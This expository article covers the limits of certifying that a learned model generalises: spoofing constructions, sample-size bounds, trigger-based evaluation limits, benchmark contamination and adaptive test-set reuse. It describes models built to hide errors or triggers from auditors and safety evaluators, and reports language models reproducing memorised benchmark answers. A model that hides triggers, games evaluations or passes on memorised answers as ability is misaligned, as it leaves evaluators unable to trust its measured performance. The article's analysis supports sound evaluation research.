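# Computational limits on testing whether a learned model generalises

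## The evaluator's problem and the ideas needed to state it

A machine-learning model generalises if it gives correct answers on inputs outside its training examples. People usually check this by trying the model on new cases whose correct answers they already know. Sometimes no new cases are available, and an evaluator must judge from the model and its training examples alone. What the evaluator can determine is a question for both learning theory, the mathematics of inferring rules from examples, and computational complexity, the study of how much time problems take to solve. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can build a model that is right on every training example and no better than a coin flip elsewhere, but that the evaluator cannot distinguish from a perfect one. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, this holds for every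 test that runs in reasonable time. Without any assumptions, it still holds for every test that is much faster than the developer's own computation.

### A drug company's model

In one example, Moitra and colleagues imagine a pharmaceutical company that runs a large study comparing drug A with drug B for a disease that depends on many genetic factors. The company publishes the results together with a complicated model that recommends one of the two drugs for each patient. The model fits the published results perfectly, so doctors adopt it. But the company has deliberately built the model to recommend the wrong drug for patients from one subpopulation, and hopes to profit by selling those patients a new drug C.

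An independent second trial could expose the fault, but the cost may be prohibitive. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on trials of drugs for chronic lung disease, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial (the kind regulators base approvals on) at about $19 million, and the cost of one with more than 1,000 participants at up to $77.2 million.

Medical models can fail in much the same way even when nobody cheats. Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested models that predict how patients with schizophrenia respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models were highly accurate within the trial that produced them but no better than chance in other trials. Other clinical prediction models do generalise, though modestly. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports models trained separately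 on two groups of patients, one of 594 people and one of 323. Each group's model predicted remission in the other group with a balanced accuracy of roughly 64 to 66 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In both studies, the researchers needed patients from outside the training data to find out whether their models generalised.

### Why a perfect training score proves nothing

The *target*, written f, is the true function that assigns the correct label to each input: here, the better drug for each patient. The *learner* is the algorithm, or the party running it, that receives labelled examples and outputs a *model* h, its own version of the target. The model's *training error* is the fraction of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a random input, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine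 Learning*, write as

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from the distribution D.

The training examples also come from the distribution D. The schizophrenia results may differ in this respect, because a new trial may bring in a different population of patients, and a model may fail for that reason alone. In the problem that Moitra and colleagues study, the bad model fails on the same distribution that its training examples came from.

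Anyone can compute the training error, but little follows from it, as an invented trial with ten patients shows. Suppose the company records ten yes/no genetic markers for each patient, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, all equally common. Suppose also that patients who carry the third marker do better on drug A, everyone else does better on drug B, and the other nine markers make no difference.

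| Patient | Markers 1 to 10 | Better drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110100110 | A |
| 2 | 1001011100 | B |
| 3 | 1110001011 | A |
| 4 | 0000110101 | B |
| 5 | 0101101000 | B |
| 6 | 1011110010 | A |
| 7 | 1100010111 | B |
| 8 | 0010011001 | A |
| 9 | 1000101110 | B |
| 10 | 0111000101 | A |

Suppose a model stores these ten rows and answers B for any other patient. This is a *lookup table*, a model that stores answers and applies no rule. Its training error is 0, but it is wrong about every unlisted patient who carries the third marker. That is 512 − 5 = 507 patients out of 1,024, a true error of 49.5 per cent. A model that reads the third marker has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0. The ten examples cannot distinguish the two models. They do not determine the other 1,014 answers, so 2¹⁰¹⁴ different functions fit them perfectly.

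Ten right answers out of ten are not good evidence for the lookup table, because whoever wrote it had already seen the answers. They would be decent evidence for a model that had been fixed before the trial, since a model with true error 1/2 would get all ten random patients right with probability 1/1,024. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same point with a predictor of whether papayas are tasty. It returns the stored verdict for papayas in the sample and "not tasty" for all others, and it has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1/2.

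Relying on the training score can lead a researcher to make a model generalise worse. According to *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025), 384 patients were enough for a model with 33 informative predictors to generalise, but even 1,414 were too few when a large number of uninformative predictors were added. Yet extra predictors often improve the training score, so a researcher who looks only at that score has a reason to add them.

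### Polynomial time, indistinguishability and pseudorandomness

Anyone who read the ten-row table's code would see that it memorises. A dishonest developer has to hide the memorising, and whether they can depends on how much time the evaluator has.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n⁵. Comparing one patient's n markers with each row of an n-row table takes about n² steps. Running a model on every possible patient takes at least 2ⁿ steps. With ten markers, as in the example, there are only 1,024 possible patients, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰, and a machine that tested a billion patients a second would need about 40 trillion years. Complexity theorists call any polynomial-time algorithm *efficient*, even one that takes n⁵⁰ steps.

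Two random objects are *indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm, given one of them, can tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing. This means that the advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and one over every other fixed power of n. For example, a good cipher with a secret key produces indistinguishable encryptions of the digits 0 and 1. Anyone who has the key, or the time to try all keys, can tell which is which, but an efficient algorithm without the key can't do noticeably better than guessing.

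A string of bits is *pseudorandom* if a short, efficient program produced it but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random string. For example, a program might stretch 100 random bits into a million. If it merely repeats the 100 bits ten thousand times, a tester can catch it by comparing the first hundred bits with the second hundred. A good generator leaves no pattern that an efficient algorithm can find, even though it can output at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Such generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

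Pseudorandom strings can be used to hide wrong answers. Replacing some bits of a random string with coin flips produces another random string. So if the correct labels already look random to the tester, a list with many wrong labels can look the same.

### What a tester may hold

The *tester* is the algorithm, or the party running it, that must decide whether a given model generalises. What it can achieve depends on four resources.

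The evaluator may have the training examples. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) calls the task "auditing" when the verifier can read the training data and "certification" when it cannot. By these definitions, the tester of Moitra and colleagues is an auditor, because it can read the training data.

The evaluator may have the model's code, in which case it can inspect every instruction and run the model on any input. A customer who can only send questions to a company's server has much less access.

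The tester may be able to get new inputs without labels, such as the genetic profiles of people who never took either drug. Running the model on these inputs shows what it would recommend, but not whether the recommendation is right. Moitra and colleagues give the tester different access to inputs in different proofs. In the proof that relies on cryptography, the tester can check whether a string is a valid input but cannot produce new valid ones. This restriction is necessary because every correct label in that construction is 1, so the tester would know the label of any new input it produced. In part of the proof that needs no assumptions, every string of n bits is a valid input, so the tester can produce as many inputs as it likes but doesn't have their labels.

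Last, the tester may be able to get *fresh labelled examples*. These are inputs from D, with their correct labels, that the learner neither saw nor influenced. With enough of them, the difficulty disappears because the tester can measure how often the model is right.

### The game

Moitra and colleagues give the tester the training examples, the code, and the general procedure that generates inputs and labels, but not the secret random choices made inside that procedure. The rest of the setup is a game between learner and tester, in which inputs are n bits long.

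1. The public procedure picks a distribution D over inputs of length n and a target f that labels each input 0 or 1. Someone draws m inputs independently from D and labels them with f.
2. The learner receives these m labelled examples and flips a coin that the tester never sees. On heads it outputs a model with true error 0. On tails it outputs a model with true error 1/2. Both models are right on all m examples.
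3. The tester receives the examples and the model's code, and must name the coin. Guessing is right half the time. The tester wins if it is right with probability above 2/3.

The learner starts with no more information about the target than the tester has. On heads it must efficiently learn f from the m examples. Its only advantages are its private random choices and, in the weaker version of the game, more computing time.

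A learner's success at this game is called *spoofing*. The learner outputs a model h from the examples X₁, …, Xₘ and their labels, and X is a new random input from D. An efficient learner *strongly spoofs* f, or *c-weakly spoofs* it for some fixed number c, if all the conditions in the matching column hold.

| | Strong spoofing | c-weak spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | h(Xᵢ) = f(Xᵢ) for every i | the same |
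| Good case | with probability 1/2, Pr[h(X) = f(X)] = 1 | with probability 1/2 ± o(1), Pr[h(X) = f(X)] = 1 − o(1) |
| Bad case | with probability 1/2, Pr[h(X) = f(X)] = 1/2 | with probability 1/2 ± o(1), Pr[h(X) = f(X)] = 1/2 ± o(1) |
| Tester | no efficient algorithm can name the case with accuracy above 2/3 | every randomised algorithm that runs in O(nᶜ) time fails, for infinitely many n, to name the case with accuracy above 2/3 |

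The symbol o(1) stands for any quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In weak spoofing, the good model may make a few mistakes and the bad one may do slightly better or worse than a coin flip, as long as these deviations vanish for long inputs. O(nᶜ) means at most a constant times nᶜ steps. With c = 2 and inputs of 1,000 bits, the tester can take on the order of a million steps, while the learner may take n⁵ steps, which is a million billion.

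The definition of a c-weak spoofer requires only that each fast tester fail at infinitely many input lengths n, so a fast tester may still succeed at almost every length. An evaluator with one model, whose inputs have a fixed length, cannot tell from the definition whether the tester fails at that length. Neither definition excludes a tester that is right 60 per cent of the time, either, because that is below the 2/3 threshold.

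The weak notion is needed because nobody can currently prove the strong one without assumptions. If P = PSPACE, every problem solvable with polynomial memory could also be solved in polynomial time. Moitra and colleagues point out that an efficient tester could then always work out a good approximation of the target and estimate the model's accuracy over the whole distribution. Hardly any complexity theorist expects P to equal PSPACE, but no one has ruled it out, so an unconditional theorem has to give the learner more time than the tester.

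### Sound and complete tests

An evaluator certifying a model must either accept or reject it, and either decision can be wrong. A test is *complete* if it almost always accepts a model with low true error, and *sound* if it almost never accepts a model with high true error. A useful test needs both properties, because a test that accepts every model is complete and one that rejects every model is sound.

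Both words come from the theory of proof systems, where soundness concerns whatever statement the prover sets out to prove. In model audits, that statement is often about a fixed set of audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can engineer the training data so that the model provably scores above 99 per cent on the audit set but gets less than 30 per cent right on fresh samples from the same distribution. The cryptographic proof is valid even though the true error is above 0.7, so an evaluator needs a definition of soundness that refers to true error.

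In that sense, the theorems rule out a test that is both sound and complete in the spoofing game. The arithmetic is short. Let a be the probability that a test accepts the learner's perfect model, and b the probability that it accepts the coin-flip model. A tester who answers "perfect" whenever the test accepts names the coin correctly with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b),

which exceeds 2/3 exactly when a − b exceeds 1/3. Where spoofing succeeds, a − b can be at most 1/3. (For weak spoofing this applies to the fast tests, at the input lengths where they fail, and up to terms that vanish as n grows.) So a test that accepts 99 per cent of the perfect models must also accept about 66 per cent of the coin-flip ones. If the evaluator tightens it until only 1 per cent of the coin-flip models get through, it will accept at most about 34 per cent of the perfect ones.

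The drug company's fraud was subtler than a coin-flip model, since it harmed only one group of patients and might have left a true error of 1 per cent. The theorems still rule out a complete test that reliably rejects every model with a true error of 1 per cent or more, because such a test would also reject the coin-flip models.

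## Testing with fresh labelled examples

A tester can win the spoofing game with a single fresh labelled example. It runs the model on that example and answers "perfect" if the model is right and "coin flip" if it is wrong. This answer is always correct for perfect models and correct half the time for coin-flip ones, so the tester wins with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 3/4, which is above the definition's limit of 2/3. Evaluating real models is harder because most are neither perfect nor useless, so the evaluator has to measure how often they fail.

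### The procedure and its sample sizes

The test has four steps. Fixing the model comes first, so that the developer cannot store the answers in a lookup table.

1. Fix the model. The developer hands over the final code, or publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, and cannot change it afterwards.
2. Draw m new inputs independently from the distribution D and find out their correct labels.
3. Run the model on these inputs and count its errors.
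4. Compute from the count a bound on the true error.

A model that guesses binary labels at random gets k fresh examples all right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it makes at least one mistake on ten examples 99.9 per cent of the time. A mediocre model with a true error of 25 per cent is much more likely to pass, getting all ten right with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6 per cent.

To measure the true error of an arbitrary model, the evaluator can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Here each quantity is 1 if the model errs on an example and 0 if it doesn't. For any tolerance t,

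Pr[|observed error − true error| > t] ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least ln(40)/(2t²). For a tolerance of one percentage point (t = 0.01), m must be at least 18,445. This minimum is proportional to 1/t², so a measurement ten times as precise needs a hundred times as many examples.

Often the evaluator only wants to know whether a certain kind of error occurs at all. If the model makes that error with frequency e, it makes none on m examples with probability (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). This bound falls to 0.05 when m is ln(20)/e, or about 3/e. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a failure that occurs once in a thousand inputs. The first failure appears after 1,000 inputs on average, but an evaluator needs 2,996 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one and 4,606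 for a 99 per cent chance.

| Aim, at 95 per cent confidence | Fresh examples |
|---|---|
| Catch a coin-flip model | 5 |
| Measure the true error to within 5 points | 738 |
| Measure it to within 1 point | 18,445 |
| Measure it to within 0.1 point | about 1.84 million |
| See at least one error that occurs once in 100 inputs | 300 |
| See at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 inputs | 2,996 |

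These numbers do not depend on the length of the inputs, the size of the model or the developer's computing power. The guarantee also holds if the developer is dishonest, because it relies only on the examples being drawn at random.

To turn the count into a decision, an evaluator might accept a model only if 300 examples produce no error. This test is sound against models with a true error of 1 per cent or more, since it accepts them at most 5 per cent of the time. But it is not very complete, because a model with a true error of 0.1 per cent, which most evaluators would be happy to certify, passes only 74 per cent of the time. Allowing a few errors would let more good models through, but the evaluator would need a larger sample to keep out the bad ones.

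If the drug company's model were guessing at random, testing it on ten patients would expose it. The subtler fraud has a true error of 1 per cent, so it would take about 300 patients to produce a single visible error, and even that would look like an honest mistake. The evaluator has to sample from a particular subpopulation to show that the mistakes fall on it. If that subpopulation makes up 1 per cent of patients, measuring its error rate to within one percentage point takes 18,445 of its members, or about 1.8 million patients drawn at random. Labels are also hard to obtain, because a patient in a trial usually takes only one of the two drugs, so nobody observes directly which would have been better.

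### Errors that are rare in the test and common in use

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the distribution that the test examples came from. If users' inputs come from a different one, a model can do well in the test and badly in use. Moitra and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car company that releases a set of images with a classifier that labels them correctly. The company has designed the classifier to fail in extreme lighting and weather, which are rare and hard to collect data on. A driver in a snowy region may meet those conditions on nearly every trip.

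Srivastava proves a lower bound on the evaluator's error in this situation. The evaluator is passive, which means that it draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, observes the model's outputs and then estimates the model's average loss in use. (A loss is a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.) The bound compares a safe model with an unsafe one that misbehaves only on certain inputs, the triggers, and it has four symbols:

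- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in actual use is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs.
- m is the number of test inputs.

Whatever rule the evaluator uses, its estimate for at least one of the two models will be off, on average, by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

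Suppose heavy snow appears in one test image in 10,000 but in 40 per cent of images from a northern town. The unsafe classifier is wrong on every snowy image and right on all others, so L = 1. With 1,000 test images, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905 and the bound is 0.1 × 0.905, or about 9 percentage points. The evaluator has to distinguish a model that never fails in the town from one that fails 40 per cent of the time, and the test set will probably contain no snowy images. With 30,000 test images the bound drops to half a percentage point, which agrees with the 3/ε rule.

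In the proof, the sample contains no trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. The two models then produce the same outputs, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both, although their losses in use differ by at least δL. The errors of this estimate for the two models therefore add up to at least δL, and average at least δL/2. This argument gives a lower bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ, twice the published bound. Srivastava gets the smaller bound by first converting the estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

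Choosing test inputs cleverly does not always help. In another of Srivastava's constructions, a random hash function scatters the triggers over the whole input space, and an evaluator who makes m queries has at most an mε probability of finding a trigger, no matter how they choose the queries. But triggers in this construction are, on average, no more common in use than in the test.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of a different theorem still contains abandoned calculations. The passive bound can be checked by hand and holds under its strong assumptions. The unsafe model must behave exactly like the safe one on every input that isn't a trigger, and the evaluator must have no samples from actual use. Srivastava notes that the models are worst-case constructions and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. A real classifier that fails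 in heavy snow would probably do somewhat worse in light snow too, which could reveal the problem.

If the evaluator can get labelled examples from where people will use the model, the difficulty mostly disappears. Six random images from the northern town would include a snowy one with about 95 per cent probability, since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047. For the car, an evaluator could also guess which conditions matter and collect more images of them. But an obscure combination of genetic markers might define the drug company's subpopulation, in which case the evaluator would not know whom to recruit.

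### Test items that the learner has already seen

Luck and colleagues' provider deliberately exploited its advance knowledge of the audit data. Test items can also leak by accident, because developers train large language models on text and code from the public internet, and many test sets are public.

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a fraction q of the test items and is right on a fraction p of the others. Its expected score is

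q + (1 − q)p.

A model that has memorised the answers to 60 of 100 test items and guesses the rest by coin flip scores 80 on average. A model that has memorised none of them but is right 80 per cent of the time has the same average score. To work out from the score how accurate a model is on items it has not memorised, the evaluator needs to know what fraction of the test it has memorised.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that developers widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a bug report that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026)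 gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, faulty tests and memorisation.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, which is about 82 problems or 16.4 per cent of the whole set. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults. The 59.4 per cent is the rate of faulty marking in a subset that OpenAI picked because models failed on it, not an estimate of how much any model has memorised. If a model without inside knowledge failed all the faulty problems, it could score at most 83.6 per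 cent on the whole set, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

The faulty tests also provided evidence of memorisation, since a model that passes a test that requires an unstated detail may have seen the detail before. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter with a specific name that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the information that the project had added a parameter of that name in about the right version.

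To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each problem and its official solution, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A separate model rated how much specific information the questioned model revealed. In cases rated as strong, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models reproduced the official repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini produced details of its description and repair. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

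So the three models had seen at least some of the answers during training. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it published no estimate of q for the whole benchmark, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorisation from the scores. Testing whether a model can recite a repair doesn't measure that effect either, because a model that recites it might also have been able to work it out, and one that fails to recite it may still have learned something useful from seeing it.

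OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its questioning turned up fewer and milder cases and no complete repair, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others are so lax that incomplete repairs pass. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so if the estimate is right, the leading model must have passed a good number of broken tasks. The sample sizes in the table above assume correct labels, which keeping the examples secret would not have ensured.

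### Using one test set many times

A test set can become unreliable with repeated use, even if its labels are correct and secret and the evaluator reveals only scores. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs with yes/no labels, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject may submit as many lists of answers as they like.

1. The developer submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. Their scores cluster around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.
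2. It keeps the lists that score above 50 per cent. There are about 500 of them, and their average score is about 51.3 per cent.
3. For each input, it takes the majority vote of the lists it kept.

Each of these lists is right on any one input with probability 0.513, a bias too small to notice. But the errors of different lists are independent, so the biases add up over 500 votes, and the majority is right on about 71 per cent of the test inputs. For a coin-flip model fixed in advance, the probability of such a score is below one in 10³⁹ by Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality does not apply here because the developer built the final list from the scores, and a model made this way would still be right only half the time on new inputs.

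Machine-learning competitions are exposed to this kind of attack because competitors on platforms such as Kaggle can submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that the error of such a leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

The harm comes from adaptivity, where the developer chooses each submission in light of earlier scores. If the developer fixes all k models before the evaluator draws the test set, the chance that at least one score is off by more than t is at most k times the chance for a single model. Measuring 1,000 such models to within one point then takes about 53,000 examples, less than three times as many as for one model. Adaptive choices can require far more examples. According to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), an evaluator who reports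 plain averages does no better, in the worst case, than one who splits the data and uses a fresh part for every question.

### Why an efficient evaluator runs out of answers

Two papers prove that an evaluator gains only a limited advantage by reporting something other than the plain average. They study an evaluator who holds m examples from an unknown distribution and must answer questions of the form "what fraction of the distribution has this property?" A model's true error is one such fraction. An analyst asks the questions and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. An answer is accurate if it is close to the true fraction for the whole distribution.

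*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient evaluator can accurately answer slightly more than m³ such questions if one-way functions exist. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to a constant times m².

In both proofs, the analyst uses its questions to find out which examples the evaluator holds. It sets up a population of 2,000m people, each with a serial number and a secret encryption key. The evaluator gets the records of m random people. The analyst knows every record but doesn't know which ones the evaluator has. For each question, the analyst assigns a value to every person, encrypts it with that person's key and asks for the population average. With unlimited time, the evaluator could break the encryption and compute the average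 exactly. An efficient evaluator can read only the values of the m people whose keys it holds, so its answer has to depend on them.

The analyst chooses the values with a fingerprinting code, which cryptographers developed to trace pirated films. The distributor marks each customer's copy differently, so that if several customers mix their copies and leak the result, the distributor can still identify at least one of them. In the proof, the m people in the sample correspond to the pirates, and the evaluator's answers correspond to the leaked film. Once the analyst has identified someone in the sample, it sets that person's value to zero in all later questions, which leaves the evaluator with one fewer useful record.

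In Hardt and Ullman's version, this continues until at most 500 useful records are left. The analyst then asks a question whose true answer is close to either 0 or 1/500. With a fixed positive probability, every remaining record shows a zero in both cases, so the evaluator cannot determine which answer is right. Identifying each person takes about m² questions, so the total is about m³. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total to m² by using a code that gathers evidence about everyone in the sample at once.

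Cryptography is needed only because the evaluator might extract information from the part of a question that concerns people outside its sample. Hardt and Ullman prove the m³ limit without any assumption for evaluators who look only at how a question applies to their own examples, such as those who report plain averages. Both results require long inputs. If m is much larger than 2ⁿ, where n is the input length, the sample contains nearly every possible input in the right proportion, and the evaluator can answer any question. When n is on the order of m², Steinke and Ullman show that even an evaluator with unlimited time fails. Hardt and Ullman point out that genetic studies often have hundreds of patients and millions of relevant positions in the genome.

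The theorems concern the worst case. The analyst in the proofs knows the whole population in advance and asks about encrypted values that no scientist would care about. For a sample of 10,000, the construction uses a population of 20 million and on the order of 20 million squared, or 4 × 10¹⁴, questions. Nobody will submit that many models to a test. Still, the proofs rule out a general-purpose method that would let an efficient evaluator reuse one test set without limit. The majority-vote attack takes just a thousand submissions, but it works only against an evaluator who reports plain scores.

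### Answering with noise

An evaluator can come close to the m² limit by adding a little random noise to its answers. The technique comes from differential privacy, a standard for protecting people in a database. An algorithm satisfies it if replacing any one record hardly changes the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that answers from such an algorithm remain valid for the whole distribution even when each question depends on earlier answers.

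An analyst can tailor a question to the sample only if earlier answers have revealed something about it. If each answer depends very little on any one example, then so does the next question, and the example is nearly as good as a fresh one. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes two further properties that make this practical. Nothing an analyst does with the answers can weaken the protection, and the combined effect of many questions can be bounded, so an evaluator can work out in advance how many questions it can safely answer.

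*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave the sharpest general analysis of the three possibilities. The table applies its formulas to k = 10,000 questions and a tolerance of t = 0.01. The formulas leave out constant factors, and the one for noisy answers also leaves out logarithmic factors, so the figures only show how the three possibilities compare.

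| Situation | Examples needed, roughly | For 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst fixes all questions in advance | log(k)/t² | 92,000 |
| Adaptive questions, noisy answers | √k/t² | 1 million |
| Adaptive questions, plain averages | k/t² | 100 million |

At a fixed tolerance t, needing √k/t² examples for k questions means that m examples are enough for about m² questions, which is where the hardness results begin. Bassily and colleagues also describe methods that can answer exponentially many adaptive questions, but their running time is proportional to a power of the number of possible inputs. This makes them impractical when the inputs are patients with a hundred genetic markers. An evaluator with enough computing time can therefore answer many more questions with the same examples than an efficient one can.

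Evaluators can also save examples by revealing less. In the "reusable holdout" method, the analyst submits an estimate with each question, and the evaluator corrects it only if it is wrong. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) gives the number of examples needed to check k estimates while correcting at most ℓ of them as about √ℓ · log(k)/t², so an analyst who is usually right uses up very little of the test set.

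Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to competitions. It announces a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Someone who submits a thousand lists of coin flips will see the same number nearly every time, and so can't tell which lists to keep. The largest error grows at most like the cube root of log(k)/m, however the competitor chooses their submissions. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the Ladder only has to be accurate about the best model so far. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that a leaderboard error of 0.01 requires about a million examples, and points out that a competitor can defeat the method by opening a new account for every submission.

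In practice, reuse may do less damage than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to one Kaggle competition, on judging the quality of photographs, and found little overfitting. The errors of the public leaderboard were generally no larger than chance would produce, and the Ladder would have ranked the competitors in nearly the same way. This is weak evidence about other settings. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and how precisely it reports scores, and it decides the final ranking on a separate part of the test set, so competitors gain nothing by overfitting the public part. Even so, Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. A developer that wants to advertise a high public score has more reason to overfit than those competitors did. If the labels are public, it can also compute its scores privately, and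 the evaluator cannot limit them or add noise.

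## Testing the data alone for a learnable pattern

An evaluator who cannot get fresh labelled examples might examine only the training data. If the labels follow a rule that a learner could find, a model that generalises is possible. If they look random, a model with a perfect training score has probably memorised them. This test works for simple rules, but if one-way functions exist, a short program can generate labels that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

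### Pseudorandom functions

A random function gives every input an independent coin flip as its label. For inputs of 100 bits, writing one down takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1984 how to imitate such a function with a short program. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, define a family of pseudorandom functions as a set of functions Fₛ, one for each secret key s, with two properties:

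- Anyone who has s and x can compute Fₛ(x) efficiently.
- If the key is random, no efficient algorithm without it can distinguish Fₛ from a truly random function, even if the algorithm may choose inputs one after another and see their values.

An evaluator with training data has less power than this, because the inputs in the data are random and the evaluator cannot choose more.

The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its input. Write G₀(s) for the left half of its output and G₁(s) for the right half. The key is the root of a binary tree, and each string in the tree has two children, the two halves that G produces from it. To find the value of an input, read its bits in order, going left for 0 and right for 1, and output the string at the end of the path. For a three-bit input this gives, for example,

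Fₛ(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

Suppose the key is 101, and a toy generator turns 101 into 010001, 010 into 110111 and 111 into 100001.

1. The first input bit is 0, so take the left half of G(101), which is 010.
2. The second bit is 1, so take the right half of G(010), which is 111.
3. The third bit is 0, so take the left half of G(111), which is 100.

The value is the bit string 100. Its first bit, 1, can serve as a yes/no label. A three-bit key offers no protection, since anyone can try all eight keys. With keys and inputs of 100 bits, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 100 runs of the generator.

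The values look random because the strings in the tree can be replaced with truly random ones, level by level from the top, with almost no effect on what an efficient tester can detect. The two strings below the root are the halves of G(s), which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from two random strings. Once replaced, they are random keys for the level below, where the same argument applies. After n levels every leaf is random. The q leaves a tester looks at depend on at most q strings at each level, so if one replacement gives the tester an advantage of at most ε, all of them together give at most nqε. For an efficient tester and a good generator, this bound still shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n. Generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, so the same is true of pseudorandom functions.

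Suppose someone labels 150 random patients with the first bit of Fₛ, using a 100-bit key. A program that contains the key gets every patient right. A tester with unlimited time could find the key by trying all 2¹⁰⁰, and could rule out a chance fit because the probability that any key fits 150 coin flips is at most 2¹⁰⁰/2¹⁵⁰, less than one in 10¹⁵. So the data contain enough information to identify the rule, but an efficient tester cannot detect that a rule exists. An efficient data test that rejects coin-flip labels must therefore reject these labels too, although a perfect model for them exists.

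An honest developer could not have learned that model efficiently from the 150 patients either, so anyone who has it must have obtained the key some other way. A pseudorandom function is therefore not enough for strong spoofing, where the learner starts with the same examples as the tester and must be able to produce a perfect model.

### Refutation

A lookup table fits any data set in which no input appears with two different labels, so a test for patterns must look for functions from a restricted class. *Refutation* is the task of distinguishing data labelled by some function in the class from data labelled by coin flips. The test must output "structure" with probability at least 2/3 when a function in the class produced the labels, and "noise" with probability at least 2/3 when coin flips did. It may output either when the labels follow a rule outside the class.

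In the invented trial with ten patients and ten genetic markers, the class might be the ten rules "drug A if the patient carries marker j, otherwise drug B". The test tries each rule on all ten patients and outputs "structure" if at least one fits. Here, the rule for the third marker does. If the labels were coin flips, the probability that at least one rule would fit is at most 10/1,024, or about 1 per cent.

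Trying every function becomes impossible when the class is large, but some classes, unlike pseudorandom functions, have a faster test. For example, suppose drug A is better whenever the patient carries an odd number of markers from some unknown subset. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n markers, but a tester can find out in polynomial time whether any of them fits the data by solving a system of linear equations.

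### Why refuting is as hard as learning

Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, proved that a class has an efficient refutation test if and only if it has an efficient learner. His theorem assumes that some function in the class fits every label, and it requires the learner to succeed for every input distribution. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, proved a version for one fixed input distribution and noisy labels, which only have to correlate with some function in the class. In this version, the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class.

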